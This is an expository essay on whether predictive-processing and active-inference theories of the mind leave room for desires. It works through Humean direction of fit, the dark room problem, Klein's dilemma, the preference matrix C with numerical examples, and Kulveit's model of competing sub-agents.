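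These tests are still needed when investigators can look inside a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that investigators must consider mechanisms as well as behaviour, because behaviour can mislead. The rock in the pipe supports the claim that behaviour can mislead, and mechanisms are valuable evidence when nobody can run the relevant experiment. But someone who took an actor-critic system apart would find one part that aims for accurate predictions and another that aims for high ones. To discover that the whole system pursues reward, they would have to change the rewards and watch what it does, or work out what it would do from how its parts fit together.

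## Does a mind that runs on prediction still have desires?

An actor-critic system has one part that predicts reward and another that pursues it, but some defenders of predictive processing think that a brain contains only predictions. If they are right, the usual explanation of why a thirsty person reaches for a cup, that she wants a drink and believes the cup holds water, may be false and not merely incomplete. Desire could turn out to be like the temperature of a gas, which physicists traced to the motion of its molecules, adding to what people already knew about heat. It could also turn out to be like phlogiston, the substance chemists thought escaped from burning wood until they explained burning by oxygen.

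### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The usual explanation of why people act follows the Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) defines this as the view that explaining why someone acts to achieve something requires both a belief and a desire, that desires cannot be reduced to beliefs, and that only desires move people to act. "Desire" here covers every attitude in favour of something, from a craving for salt to the judgement that helping a neighbour would be decent.

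Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by direction of fit, which concerns what should change when a mental state and the world disagree. A belief should change to match the world, so someone who believes it is raining should drop the belief on seeing a clear sky. A farmer who wants rain has no such reason to stop wanting it, and might pay for cloud seeding instead, because the world should change to match a desire.

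Beliefs and desires can also vary independently. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). Suppose two people each think a cup is 90% likely to hold water, and reaching for it takes 2 units of effort. Water is worth 10 units to the first person, who is thirsty, and 1 unit to the second. Reaching is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to the first and 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 to the second, so only the first reaches. Even the first person wouldn't reach if they thought the chance of finding water was below 20%. Standard models of economic choice and of learning from reward represent probability and value separately.

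A critic of the Humean theory can still accept the two directions of fit. Anti-Humeans often hold that some beliefs can move people to act without a separate desire. They then have to explain why people sometimes revise such a belief and sometimes act to make it true.

### The desert landscape

Friston has used the phrase "desert landscape" to describe a view of the mind that includes predictions but no goals, rewards or drives. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark hold that goals and desires are not fundamentally different from beliefs and predictions. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later. Colin Klein, a philosopher who criticizes the theory, describes it in *Predictive Processing* (2020) as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

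Clark states the view more mildly in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He holds that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions, so that a single construct fills the roles of both belief and desire. Desire would then be real but explained by something more basic, like temperature, rather than nonexistent, like phlogiston. Defenders of the theory do not always make clear whether they are explaining desire or denying that it exists.

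The view is attractive partly because it might explain where goals come from. Van de Cruys and colleagues complain that ordinary explanations are circular, as when someone says that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. This is unfair to many ordinary explanations, since if we say that someone wants a drink, we can also predict what else she will do. But such explanations do not tell us how she came to have her goals, and a theory that did would be worth having.

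### Why not stay in a dark room?

If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, an animal should apparently look for a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens and stay there until it starves. This objection is known as the dark room problem, and a review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently restated it.

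The standard answer is that surprise depends on what each creature's model makes probable. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, point out that most agents would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising, however monotonous it was. Similarly, a fish stranded on a dry bank is in a highly surprising state, in the technical sense, even if nothing around it changes.

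Defenders add optimistic priors to explain why a person walks out of the room. These are predictions of favourable states that resist revision and so drive action. The brain predicts a full stomach, enough water and a body temperature of about 37°C. As hours pass without food, signals from the body depart further from these predictions. The brain gives the predictions such high precision that it doesn't abandon them, so the person gets up and eats. In a 2009 simulation that Junker and colleagues describe, Friston's team first led an agent through the correct movements without letting it intervene. Once the agent could act, it reproduced the sequence it had learned to expect. This shows that an expectation can function as a goal, but the experimenters had chosen the goal.

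Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, recognises that the answer could become trivial. People halfway through a famine do not seem to expect food in any ordinary sense, and any behaviour is optimal given some set of priors. A theorist who picks the priors after seeing the behaviour can't be wrong, just as nobody can be wrong in attributing a constant utility to a rock. For hunger, physiologists can avoid this problem by measuring the range within which a body keeps its blood sugar, then predicting when the person will look for food.

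Other motives are harder to explain as predictions. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. The room would satisfy every prediction about the body, yet most people would still want to leave. Defenders of the predictive account can reply that people also make optimistic predictions, such as that they will meet friends or go on hikes. Sun and Firestone answer that this brings desires back under another name, since what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast.

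Van de Cruys and colleagues offer an account of how predictions gain their precision that doesn't mention desire. Some predictions are precise from birth, some become precise through repetition, and people pick up others from parents and peers. An activity also becomes attractive when it reduces prediction error faster than expected. On this account, a hunger striker's expectations from a political cause are temporarily more precise than those about food. This answers the objection that the theory assumes desires when it calls predictions "optimistic", because the word is then only the theorist's label. But the account explains the hunger strike only if these precisions can be measured before seeing whether the striker eats.

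Sun and Firestone raise another objection that is harder to answer. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions cause what they predict, this one should make her drink more. Defenders can reply that only precise predictions about the body's own movements engage the muscles directly, and that her forecast about the evening is not one of them. But then her brain must hold both the forecast of heavy drinking and a prediction that guides her hand towards the lemonade, without the first cancelling the second. A Humean would call the forecast a belief and the other prediction the product of a desire.

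### Where the hand is and where it should be

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, find a similar conflict in reaching for a mug. The brain moves the hand by predicting that it is already at the mug, so the same state would have to represent both where the hand is and where it should be. Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't do both at once, because precision is zero-sum. The more weight the brain gives to the prediction that moves the arm, the less it gives to signals about where the hand is.

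Suppose the mug is 10 cm away and the hand has gone 5 cm when someone knocks it back to 3 cm. The brain's estimate is again the average of the predicted and the sensed position, weighted by precision:

| Weight on the prediction | Estimate before the knock | Estimate after the knock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 9 cm | 8.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 1/2 | 7.5 cm | 6.5 cm | 1 cm |
| 1/5 | 6 cm | 4.4 cm | 1.6 cm |

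In the first row, the prediction is strong enough to move the arm, but the brain barely registers a 2 cm knock. In the last row, the brain registers most of the knock but has largely lost the prediction that was supposed to move the arm. Yet people monitor a reach while making it and correct it when something disturbs it.

Reflexes may explain some corrections, as a defender could argue, because they respond to the gap between the predicted and the actual position. The knock widens that gap from 5 cm to 7 cm, so they pull harder, without needing an accurate estimate. But reflexes don't explain how people can tell where their hand is while they move it, or how they correct their speech. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants say "head" into a microphone and hear it through headphones less than 50 milliseconds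 later, altered to sound more like "had". Within a few hundred milliseconds, they shift their vowel in the opposite direction without being aware of it. Their tongues had gone where they should, so there was no gap for a reflex to close, and the brain had to set the tongue a new target to correct the sound.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe how active inference could explain this. In their account, the brain revises its prediction of how the current tongue position will sound but keeps its prediction of the sound it is trying to make. It then uses both predictions to derive a new tongue position. They say that the revised prediction acts as a belief and describe the unchanged one as the goal. Their explanation uses only predictions, but it works only because it keeps these two separate. State feedback control, an older model of speech, makes the separation more explicit by comparing an estimate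 of the speaker's current state with a separate desired state.

The objection therefore leaves room for a brain made of predictions, as long as it distinguishes belief from desire at some level. Yon and colleagues cite studies of addiction, in which people crave drugs they do not expect to enjoy. They accept that some levels may lack the distinction, and they suggest that newer models could restore it by separating predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions. But they warn that this repair would only partly achieve the unification the theory promised. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer later answered them with a model of this general kind, in which one error signal corrects beliefs about the current state and a higher one compares an action's expected outcome with a desired outcome.

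### Klein's dilemma

A hungry person could reduce prediction error by ceasing to expect food. Klein asked why a creature whose only aim is to reduce error would not do this. Doing so would soon be fatal, as Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) note in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, but something still has to prevent it. The usual answer is that the expectation of food has too much precision to be revised.

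In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein turned that answer into a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues describe. To drive action, a prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must be practically unrevisable. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated ought to revise it.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to meet both demands. Suppose the brain bases the prediction on how often thirst has led to a drink, and counts each thirsty hour without water as a failure:

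| Record so far | Initial prediction | After ten hours without water | Failures needed to bring it below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 drinks in 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 9,000 drinks in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.899 | 8,001 |

With the short record, someone stranded in a desert would lose the prediction that drives the search for water just when they needed it most. With the long record, they would keep searching, but someone living beside a contaminated well would have to refuse its water thousands of times before the prediction changed much. The brain could make an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need others, such as for seawater and for water that belongs to someone else. Klein doubts that even simple animals could carry such a list, much of which would have to be wired in before they needed it. On the Humean theory, the person by the well comes to want bottled water instead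 and keeps her other beliefs.

The contaminated water may not be Klein's best case. A defender of the predictive account could say that the brain holds fixed a more general prediction, such as having a healthy, hydrated body, and that the prediction about drinking from the well depends on it. News of the contamination would then change what the brain expects the water to do to the body, with no need for a list of exceptions. A Humean might describe the case in much the same way, since the person still wants both to drink water and to avoid illness. The dilemma is more serious when basic preferences change. Junker and colleagues observe that a single bite can settle whether someone likes a food. One bite is very little evidence about how often a person will eat something, but it can be enough to change what she pursues.

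### What sets the precision?

Clark replies to the Humean critics that desires are counterfactual predictions of what a person would sense if she acted. When she is thirsty, her brain predicts the feel of water in her mouth as if she were already drinking. Her dry mouth doesn't match the prediction, which produces an error that drinking removes. The relative precision of such predictions determines which of them she acts on. Those that keep the body alive have high precision built in, while the precision of others changes with the situation. Clark thinks the theory is therefore no worse off than rival theories in which value and probability are represented separately.

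But every action open to her has its own counterfactual prediction. She may know just as well how it would feel to pour the water on the floor as to drink it. If precision measures only how reliable a prediction is, both predictions get the same precision. If drinking gets more precision because her body needs water, then precision also measures importance, which is the role of value in the Humean theory. Clark's 2017 description of precision allows both readings, since it refers to a signal's "estimated importance or reliability". His reply explains how a desire could move the body once selected, but not how the brain selects it.

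Saying that the person adjusts the precision to suit her purposes would not help, because, as Junker and colleagues object, this explains her agency by placing another agent inside her. They also raise the old case of a donkey halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If the two predictions are equally precise, nothing in the theory determines which bale the donkey chooses. Defenders can say that random noise in the brain would decide, but Junker and colleagues reply that the choice would then never have been equal. The appeal to noise seems better than they allow, because a Humean donkey with two equal desires also needs a tie-breaker. Their related point about intentions is stronger. A person who picks one of two equally good holidays then books flights and turns down other plans, and some philosophers think people can even act against their strongest desire. If the most precise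 prediction always determines action, whatever someone did was what she most wanted, and such cases are impossible by definition.

Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that feelings help to set precision. A healthy body stays between about 36.5 and 37.5°C, so the brain can predict its temperature reliably and treats any departure as important. The person feels the departure as discomfort they need to act on. Because many human motives have little to do with survival, Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills, such as making coffee every morning. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) also traces desire to the brain's inferences about its own feelings, and concludes that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary.

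These proposals give precision a source that investigators could study separately from the choices precision is supposed to explain. But a feeling that something is good or bad for oneself is already an attitude for or against it, so a Humean could accept the whole account as a theory of what desires are made of.

### If the mechanism does not match everyday psychology

*Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (Dewhurst, 2017) asks what should happen to talk of beliefs and desires if the brain contains nothing that corresponds to them. Dewhurst finds several mismatches between such talk and a predictive brain. People usually speak as if someone either believes that it is raining or does not, whereas a predictive brain assigns it a probability. Many predictions concern edges and gradients of light, for which everyday language has few words. A single prediction can also describe the world and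 drive action at once. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy goes further and holds that action is driven by minimising prediction error, not by what the agent wants.

Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland would conclude that beliefs and desires do not exist, like phlogiston. Fodor disagreed with Churchland about whether the brain contains such states, but both assumed that everyday psychology is a theory about the parts of the mind. William Lycan argued instead that a word can keep referring to the same thing while people correct their description of it. "Desire" might then turn out to have meant a certain kind of prediction all along. A third option is to keep everyday psychology as a useful tool, whatever the brain is like, just as people keep using everyday ideas about moving objects that are partly false but work well enough.

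Dewhurst prefers to revise the scientific vocabulary and leave everyday talk alone. Scientists would stop calling predictions "beliefs", much as they adopted "surprisal" to avoid confusion with ordinary surprise. Co-workers don't need a theory of the brain to predict that a hungry colleague heading towards the office fridge will take out the chocolate she put there that morning. Like Dennett, Dewhurst takes beliefs and desires to be real patterns in what people do and are disposed to do, not mere fictions, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for them inside the head.

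That position explains why finding only predictions in the brain would not be enough to show that desires don't exist. Chemists could drop phlogiston because oxygen explained burning without it. A theory of prediction would have to explain why the thirsty person stops reaching for the cup if she learns that it is empty or if she has just drunk a pint of water. It needs one thing that changes with news about the cup and another that can change independently with the state of her body. Whatever they are made of, these play the roles of belief and desire. A theory that left out either one would make false predictions about when she reaches, which would be a reason to reject the theory rather than the claim that she wanted a drink.

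Discoveries about the mechanism could still change parts of everyday psychology. Clark doubts that facts about persons could be independent of the processes beneath them, and expects each kind of description to constrain the other. For example, the everyday division between belief and desire may be too sharp to describe how people see themselves. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child whose idea of herself as a maths whiz motivates her until she discovers that she is not very good at maths and revises it. Before then, there might have been no correct answer to whether she believed she was good at maths or only wanted to be.

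## Where do goals appear in the equations of active inference?

The roles of belief and desire are easier to tell apart in a newer kind of active inference model, which Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Active inference and epistemic value*. The agent predicts what it would observe under each of several plans, rather than relying on optimistic priors. It compares these predictions with the outcomes it prefers, and usually follows the plan whose predictions match them best. It also favours plans that reduce its uncertainty.

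### Four matrices and a score

Most of these models divide the world into separate states and time into separate steps. The agent cannot observe the states directly, only outcomes that depend on them. Tables of probabilities, called matrices, hold what it knows and what it prefers:

| Matrix | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | How likely each outcome is in each hidden state | A full cup usually feels heavy |
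| B | How a plan changes the hidden state | Reaching usually brings the hand to the cup |
| C | Which outcomes the agent prefers, written as probabilities | Tasting water has a high probability, a dry mouth a low one |
| D | Which states are likely at the start | The cup is probably on the table |

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people make decisions from what they see, explains how the matrices work together. D gives the starting point, B predicts the states a plan would lead to, A predicts the outcomes those states would produce, and C scores the outcomes.

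The overall score of a plan is its expected free energy, and lower is better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it in a form equivalent to this, where o stands for outcomes and s for hidden states:

expected free energy = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o | C)] + average of H[P(o | s)]

The first part, the risk, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes, the same measure of distance that appears as D in the formula for free energy. It is zero when the agent predicts outcomes with exactly the probabilities in C. The second part, the expected ambiguity, measures how uncertain the outcomes would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Ambiguity is high in a dark room, where different objects look alike, and low in a well-lit one.

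A rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a plan = e^(−γ × its score) / (sum of e^(−γ × score) over all plans)

Here γ is the precision of the agent's beliefs about its plans. When γ is high, the agent almost always follows the plan with the best score, and when γ is zero, it chooses at random.

Sajid and colleagues derive expected free energy from ordinary free energy in two steps. First, they average over outcomes the agent has not observed yet. Then they introduce goals by making the model depend on a desired state of affairs, C, instead of on the plan. They argue that an agent of this kind must expect itself to minimise expected free energy, but they acknowledge that the argument doesn't determine how to construct the quantity. They reject a rival version without the ambiguity term because they want to model curious agents, and that version describes agents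 that don't seek information. Modellers therefore add C to the free energy principle rather than deducing it from the principle.

### An agent that prefers red

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. Suppose it stands on a blue tile next to a red one, and C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. According to B, the agent has a 0.1 chance of ending up on the red tile if it stays, because the floor sometimes shifts, and a 0.5 chance if it tries to move. According to A, each tile always shows its true colour, so there is no ambiguity and the score is simply the risk. In nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, the risks are:

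staying: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

moving: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

With γ set to 1, the chance of moving is e^−0.51 / (e^−0.51 + e^−1.76), or about 0.78.

The agent then explores and finds nothing but blue. It revises A, because the tile it took for red looks blue, and it may revise B if its moves do not lead where it expected. Both plans now yield blue for certain and have the same risk, 2.30 nats, so the agent is equally likely to stay or move. C has not changed, and its effect returns as soon as there is a way to reach red:

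| Situation | Chance of red (stay, move) | Preference for red in C | Chance of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| The agent learns that everything is blue | 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| A door opens that leads to red half the time | 0, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| As at the start, but the agent prefers blue | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

### Desires in all but name

Junker and colleagues argue from this example that C has every feature Humeans require of a desire. The agent uses C as the standard for choosing between plans, and C stays the same while its beliefs about its surroundings change. When the world doesn't match C, the agent tries to change the world. A and B have the opposite direction of fit, since the agent revises them to match what it observes.

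On this view, the older and newer models are different theories, which Junker and colleagues call optimistic and preference predictive processing. Only the older theory faces Klein's dilemma in its original form. In the newer theory, the thirsty person can think she is less likely to find water after ten hours without it, yet keep searching because her preference for finding it is just as strong.

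Leading defenders of active inference describe the same separation. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) discuss a diner who could take a dessert from a trolley or ask the waiter for one. Learning that it is buffet day changes her beliefs about how to get the dessert, but not how much she would like it. Low blood sugar or a diet does the reverse. They say that active inference treats value as part of prior beliefs rather than representing it separately, but also that a preference for an outcome can change without any change in what the diner knows about obtaining it. A Humean needs only this independence, and can accept calling the preference a prior belief.

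Intentions are harder to fit into the newer models. A modeller could identify an intention with the plan the agent selects, but as Junker and colleagues point out, the intention would then reduce to the beliefs and desires that produced the plan. Philosophers who think intentions have their own role, such as keeping someone to a holiday she has already booked, would reject this.

### Moving an arm and choosing to move it

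Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that active inference is compatible with desires, using a different distinction, between models of motor control and models of decision. A motor model need not contain desires, and everyday psychology doesn't imply that it should, since people don't have a separate desire for each angle of the elbow. A decision model compares plans, and Smith and colleagues identify terms in it that represent what the agent desires and how strongly.

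This distinction narrows the conflict that Yon and colleagues found in reaching for a mug. The prediction that the hand is already at the mug belongs to motor control, while the desire for a drink belongs to the decision to reach. In Krupnik's account, the agent selects a plan by its expected free energy, and simpler, reflex-like mechanisms carry it out. The conflict remains within the motor system, but it is not about whether the person has desires.

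Smith and colleagues also simulate an agent that leaves a dark room, and distinguish leaving for information from leaving for reward. "It wanted to leave" describes both cases, but they lead to different predictions. An agent that left to find out what was outside might stop exploring once it knew, whereas one that left for food would keep looking until it found some. In cases like this, the model makes everyday psychology more precise.

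The strength of a desire is harder to locate. Krupnik reports that Smith and colleagues represent it with a precision parameter, but in the red and blue example, either γ or the preference for red in C could represent it. When γ is 1 and the preference is 0.9, the chance of moving is 0.78. Raising γ to 4 increases that chance to 0.99, while raising the preference to 0.99 instead increases it to 0.90.

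C seems the better candidate. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) take the concentration of probability in C to show how strongly an agent wants its goal. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the precision of plans may reflect confidence that the agent will secure a valuable goal. This is different from wanting the goal, since someone can badly want a job and have little confidence in any plan for getting it.

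### Could C be a belief after all?

In their 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston instead interpret an agent's preference for a course of action as simply a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. They write that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief", and admit that it looks strange to people used to treating value and belief as separate.

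C does have the mathematical form of a forecast, and for a creature that lives where it thrives, it may even be an accurate one. A fish prefers water and spends nearly all its time there. But when a creature is somewhere that doesn't suit it, what it prefers differs from what it can expect. In the all-blue world, C gives red a probability of 0.9 while A and B together give it zero, and no amount of experience brings the two closer. If C were a forecast in the ordinary sense, the agent would hold two contradictory forecasts of the same event and correct only one of them.

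Junker and colleagues point out that calling C a "belief" in the technical sense does not settle its direction of fit. The agent does have something like a belief about its own behaviour, which is the 0.78 chance that it will move. This is a good forecast, but the model needs C to calculate it.

Another argument for the belief reading appeals to the free energy principle, which some of its defenders think leaves no room for desires. Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on what the principle means. If it describes a mechanism that every persisting system must have, and that mechanism excludes desires, nothing has desires. But if it means only that such systems behave as if they minimised free energy, rocks, oil drops and people may do so in very different ways, and the human way may involve desires. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) fits the weaker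 reading, since it concludes that systems will "look as if" they minimise risk and resolve ambiguity.

Krupnik thinks the dichotomy is unnecessary for a different reason. An agent can pursue its preferred states out of habit, just by predicting them and selecting the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Krupnik reserves the word "desire" for motivation that is deliberate, conscious and felt, which excludes this habitual pursuit. Desire in this sense requires the ability to delay action. Bacteria lack this ability because signals from their receptors pass directly to the molecular motor that moves them, but a honeybee can watch a scout's dance to the end before it flies off to forage.

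If Krupnik is right, C is not enough for desire, and Junker and colleagues have found something more basic than desire. Part of this disagreement is about words, because Humeans use "desire" more broadly than he does. Krupnik's account also keeps the distinction that matters to Humeans, between innate preferences for the bodily states in which a kind of animal can survive and predictions about what each action will achieve. An animal that learns that a water hole has dried up should revise the predictions and keep the preference. Calling both of them "inference" doesn't change what the animal does.

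### Where do the preferences come from?

*pymdp* (2022), which describes a Python library for building active inference agents, defines learning as revising A, B and D. This definition omits C, so someone has to supply it. Torresan and colleagues observe that these agents generally cannot learn what they should do, and that choosing C amounts to designing the reward function of an ordinary learning program. This weakens one appeal of the predictive account, that it might explain where goals come from.

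How the designer writes C also affects how well the agent does. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. Ten agents had a strong preference for a particular square at each step, and all ten succeeded from the eighth attempt on. Agents with a preference only for the final square did worse, and their success rate fell sharply around the fiftieth attempt.

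They did worse partly because the risk term can favour plans whose outcomes the agent can't predict. Suppose C gives the final square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. A familiar route to the goal passes through three squares that the agent doesn't prefer, each adding 4.61 nats of risk, and the last move adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If a plan is so unfamiliar that the agent thinks it equally likely to be on any square after each move, each of the four moves adds only 1.91 nats, for a total of 7.6. The agent may therefore rank a plan it knows nothing about above one it knows will succeed. The agents in the experiment still often reached the goal, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next. But an observer who saw one follow the unfamiliar plan might wrongly conclude that it did not want to reach the goal.

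Researchers have also let agents learn C. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives a rule in which the agent keeps a count for each outcome, adds to it whenever the outcome occurs, and prefers outcomes in proportion to their counts. Sajid and colleagues tested this kind of learning on a simulated frozen lake with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. Some agents kept falling into the hole and came to prefer it, while others came to prefer the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues consider both kinds successful because each settles into a consistent way of behaving.

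Under the same rule, the agent that prefers red would come to prefer blue just by seeing it often enough. If its counts begin at 9 for red and 1 for blue, then after 80 sightings of blue they are 9 and 81, and C gives red a probability of 0.1. People sometimes grow fond of what is familiar, but they can also live for years among things they dislike without coming to prefer them.

Junker and colleagues object to the rule by imagining a traveller in an Italian village with one restaurant. She orders at random at first, notices that she has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, begins to order it more, and ends up eating it happily for the rest of her life. Nothing in the rule would make her tire of spaghetti or let her prefer one dish over another because it tasted better. Her preferences and expectations both follow from what she has eaten, so she can hardly come to like one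 thing while expecting another.

Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If the agent updates C in the same way as its other beliefs, the theory needs few constructs, but it cannot explain how people change their desires while keeping their beliefs, or the reverse. If C has its own learning rule, the theory can explain these cases, but it has to accept something that works like desire. Junker and colleagues expect that this rule would have to be non-Bayesian.

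That last step seems too strong, because the same kind of rule could keep beliefs and preferences separate if it drew on different evidence for each. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes a method for an agent to learn its preferences from experts. An apprentice could learn this way to prefer red while learning from her own experience that nearly everything is blue. But the experts' preferences would still need an explanation. If an agent learned its preferences from experience without a teacher, the evidence would have to indicate which outcomes were good for it, as taste or relief from thirst does, and not only which were common. The theory could then keep a single kind of learning rule, but it would still need something that represents value.

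### Roles in a model and states in a brain

C closely but not exactly matches ordinary desire. People want things to happen in the world, not only to observe signs that they have. Someone who wants a friend to recover would not be satisfied with a false report of recovery. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that C can apply either to states or to outcomes, and that the software it describes uses outcomes. An agent with preferences over outcomes would score a false report as highly as a true one, so a preference over hidden states is a better model of wanting a friend to recover.

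Indifference is also hard to represent. If C gives red and blue equal probabilities, the risk is 0.37 for staying and 0 for moving, because moving is equally likely to yield either colour. The agent therefore moves with a probability of about 0.59, although it has no favourite colour. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) avoids this by setting C equal to the agent's predictions when the agent has no preference about something, which makes the risk zero for every plan. Modellers have to decide which kind of indifference they mean, because the everyday word covers both.

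Belief and desire appear in these models, as expected, because the models borrow their structure from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard engineering framework for decisions under uncertainty that normally includes a reward as well as a model of the world. In active inference, C takes the place of the reward. Junker and colleagues therefore refute the claim that a theory built on prediction must do without desires, since the newer versions of the theory include something that functions as a desire. But they show this by analyzing the model, without examining brains.

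A brain might make the choices a model predicts without storing preferences separately from beliefs, as the model does. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* distinguishes realists, who expect the brain to have the properties of the model, from non-realists, who use the model as a tool for learning about the brain and predicting what it will do. A model's success in predicting choices is compatible with either view. To support a realist view of C, the model's term for preferences, researchers would need to find one change in the brain that altered what a person pursued but not what she expected each action to achieve, and another that altered her expectations but not what she pursued. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest where to look by associating motivation with regions towards the lower middle of the frontal lobes, and the control of action with regions higher up and towards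 the sides.

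## Does knowing the predictive mechanism change what an agent is expected to do?

In practice, the predictive mechanism matters to agency only if knowing about it changes what we expect people to do. Even if researchers found that the brain stores a person's preferences and expectations in separate places, they might predict whether she will reach for a cup no better than a friend who knows she is thirsty.

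### A mind of competing predictors

Jan Kulveit thinks that knowing the predictive mechanism should change what we expect an agent to do. Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces him as the co-founder of a group that studies systems made up of people and AIs. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit (2018) offers a "best guess" model in which the brain contains many subprograms, or sub-agents. Each one tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the actual value falls short. The sub-agents work on abstract quantities deep inside the brain's hierarchy and have no direct contact with food or other people. They compete with one another, and the outcome determines what the person does. Some may also be able to model their rivals.

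If this is right, people should choose consistently when one sub-agent is in charge and less consistently when several disagree. Kulveit contrasts swapping shares for money with trading off money, free time and friendship, where many people accept very different rates in different situations. Someone who pays £20 for an extra free hour on Monday and sells one for £10 on Tuesday ends up £10 poorer with no more free time.

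Kulveit also expects people to act in ways that prove their models of the world right, even when this harms them. For example, someone whose brain strongly predicts that she will fail might cause herself to fail, because failing would match the prediction. An observer who inferred her goals from her actions would wrongly conclude that she wanted to fail.

A commenter on the post agreed that it is hard to infer what people value, but doubted that predictive processing had much to do with it. Researchers have extended predictive processing from perception to action in several ways. The commenter thought that some of these versions fail in ways that don't resemble human irrationality, and that at least one can perfectly reproduce expected-utility planning, in which an agent picks the plan whose outcomes have the highest average value. Choosing between that version and expected-utility planning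 would then be "more a question of theoretical taste".

Kulveit replied by assigning a probability of 95% to predictive processing as an account of perception, 60% to active inference as a basic design principle of the brain, 80% to the link to competing sub-agents, and only 10% to Friston's explanation of goals being complete. Kulveit also conceded a lot to the commenter by giving 99% to limited computing power being a key ingredient and attributing most human biases to it, whether or not the brain runs on prediction. Sub-agents don't require prediction either, since Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents decades earlier. Of the things Kulveit expects of people, only the tendency to prove their own models right comes from active inference itself.

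### Would an animal go back to where it thought it was?

The commenter's alternative explanation was that this tendency evolved because social creatures gain from appearing to have been right, and that it might persist even when nobody is watching. The commenter therefore proposed looking for the effect in animals that don't live in groups.

In the proposed experiment, an animal works towards a goal while false feedback makes it think it has made less progress than it has. The experimenter then switches to accurate feedback. An animal that wants to make its predictions true might undo some of its progress to get back to where it thought it was, whereas one that only wants the reward should carry on from where it really is.

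Suppose the animal earns food by raising a paw, and the paw is at 14 cm while the feedback indicates 10 cm. If the animal lowers its paw to 10 cm once the feedback is corrected, it may be restoring the situation it predicted. But as the commenter pointed out, it may instead have discovered that it was doing better than it thought and decided that less effort would do. An experimenter could reduce this problem by giving the same amount of food for each extra centimetre and making the false reading always 4 cm too low. The correction would then leave the effort and food for the next centimetre unchanged, so an animal that weighed only those would have no reason to lower its paw.

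In the commenter's other version, the animal pushes an object across the floor to a target, with false feedback about where the object is. After the correction, the animal might push the object back to where it had believed the object was. However, it might do so because it has practised the route from there and is less sure of the direct one. Training the animal equally on both routes would help rule this out.

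A clear result would test the version of active inference that Kulveit favours, but not active inference in general, because some versions predict the same behaviour as expected utility.

### Do people seek the familiar or the new?

The commenter also complained that active inference handles curiosity badly. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had compared an artificial agent that seeks knowledge with one that seeks accurate predictions. The knowledge-seeker seeks surprises and keeps trying new things, while the accuracy-seeker learns a little and then removes as many sources of novelty as it can. The commenter thought people were more like the knowledge-seeker, and expected evolution to have favoured curiosity, since engineers often find that learning programs do better with an added reward for exploring.

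An animal that knows where the good food is will keep going back there, so it will spend most of its time in familiar places whether or not it prefers what is familiar. A better test of that preference would offer it two equally good foods, one of them new.

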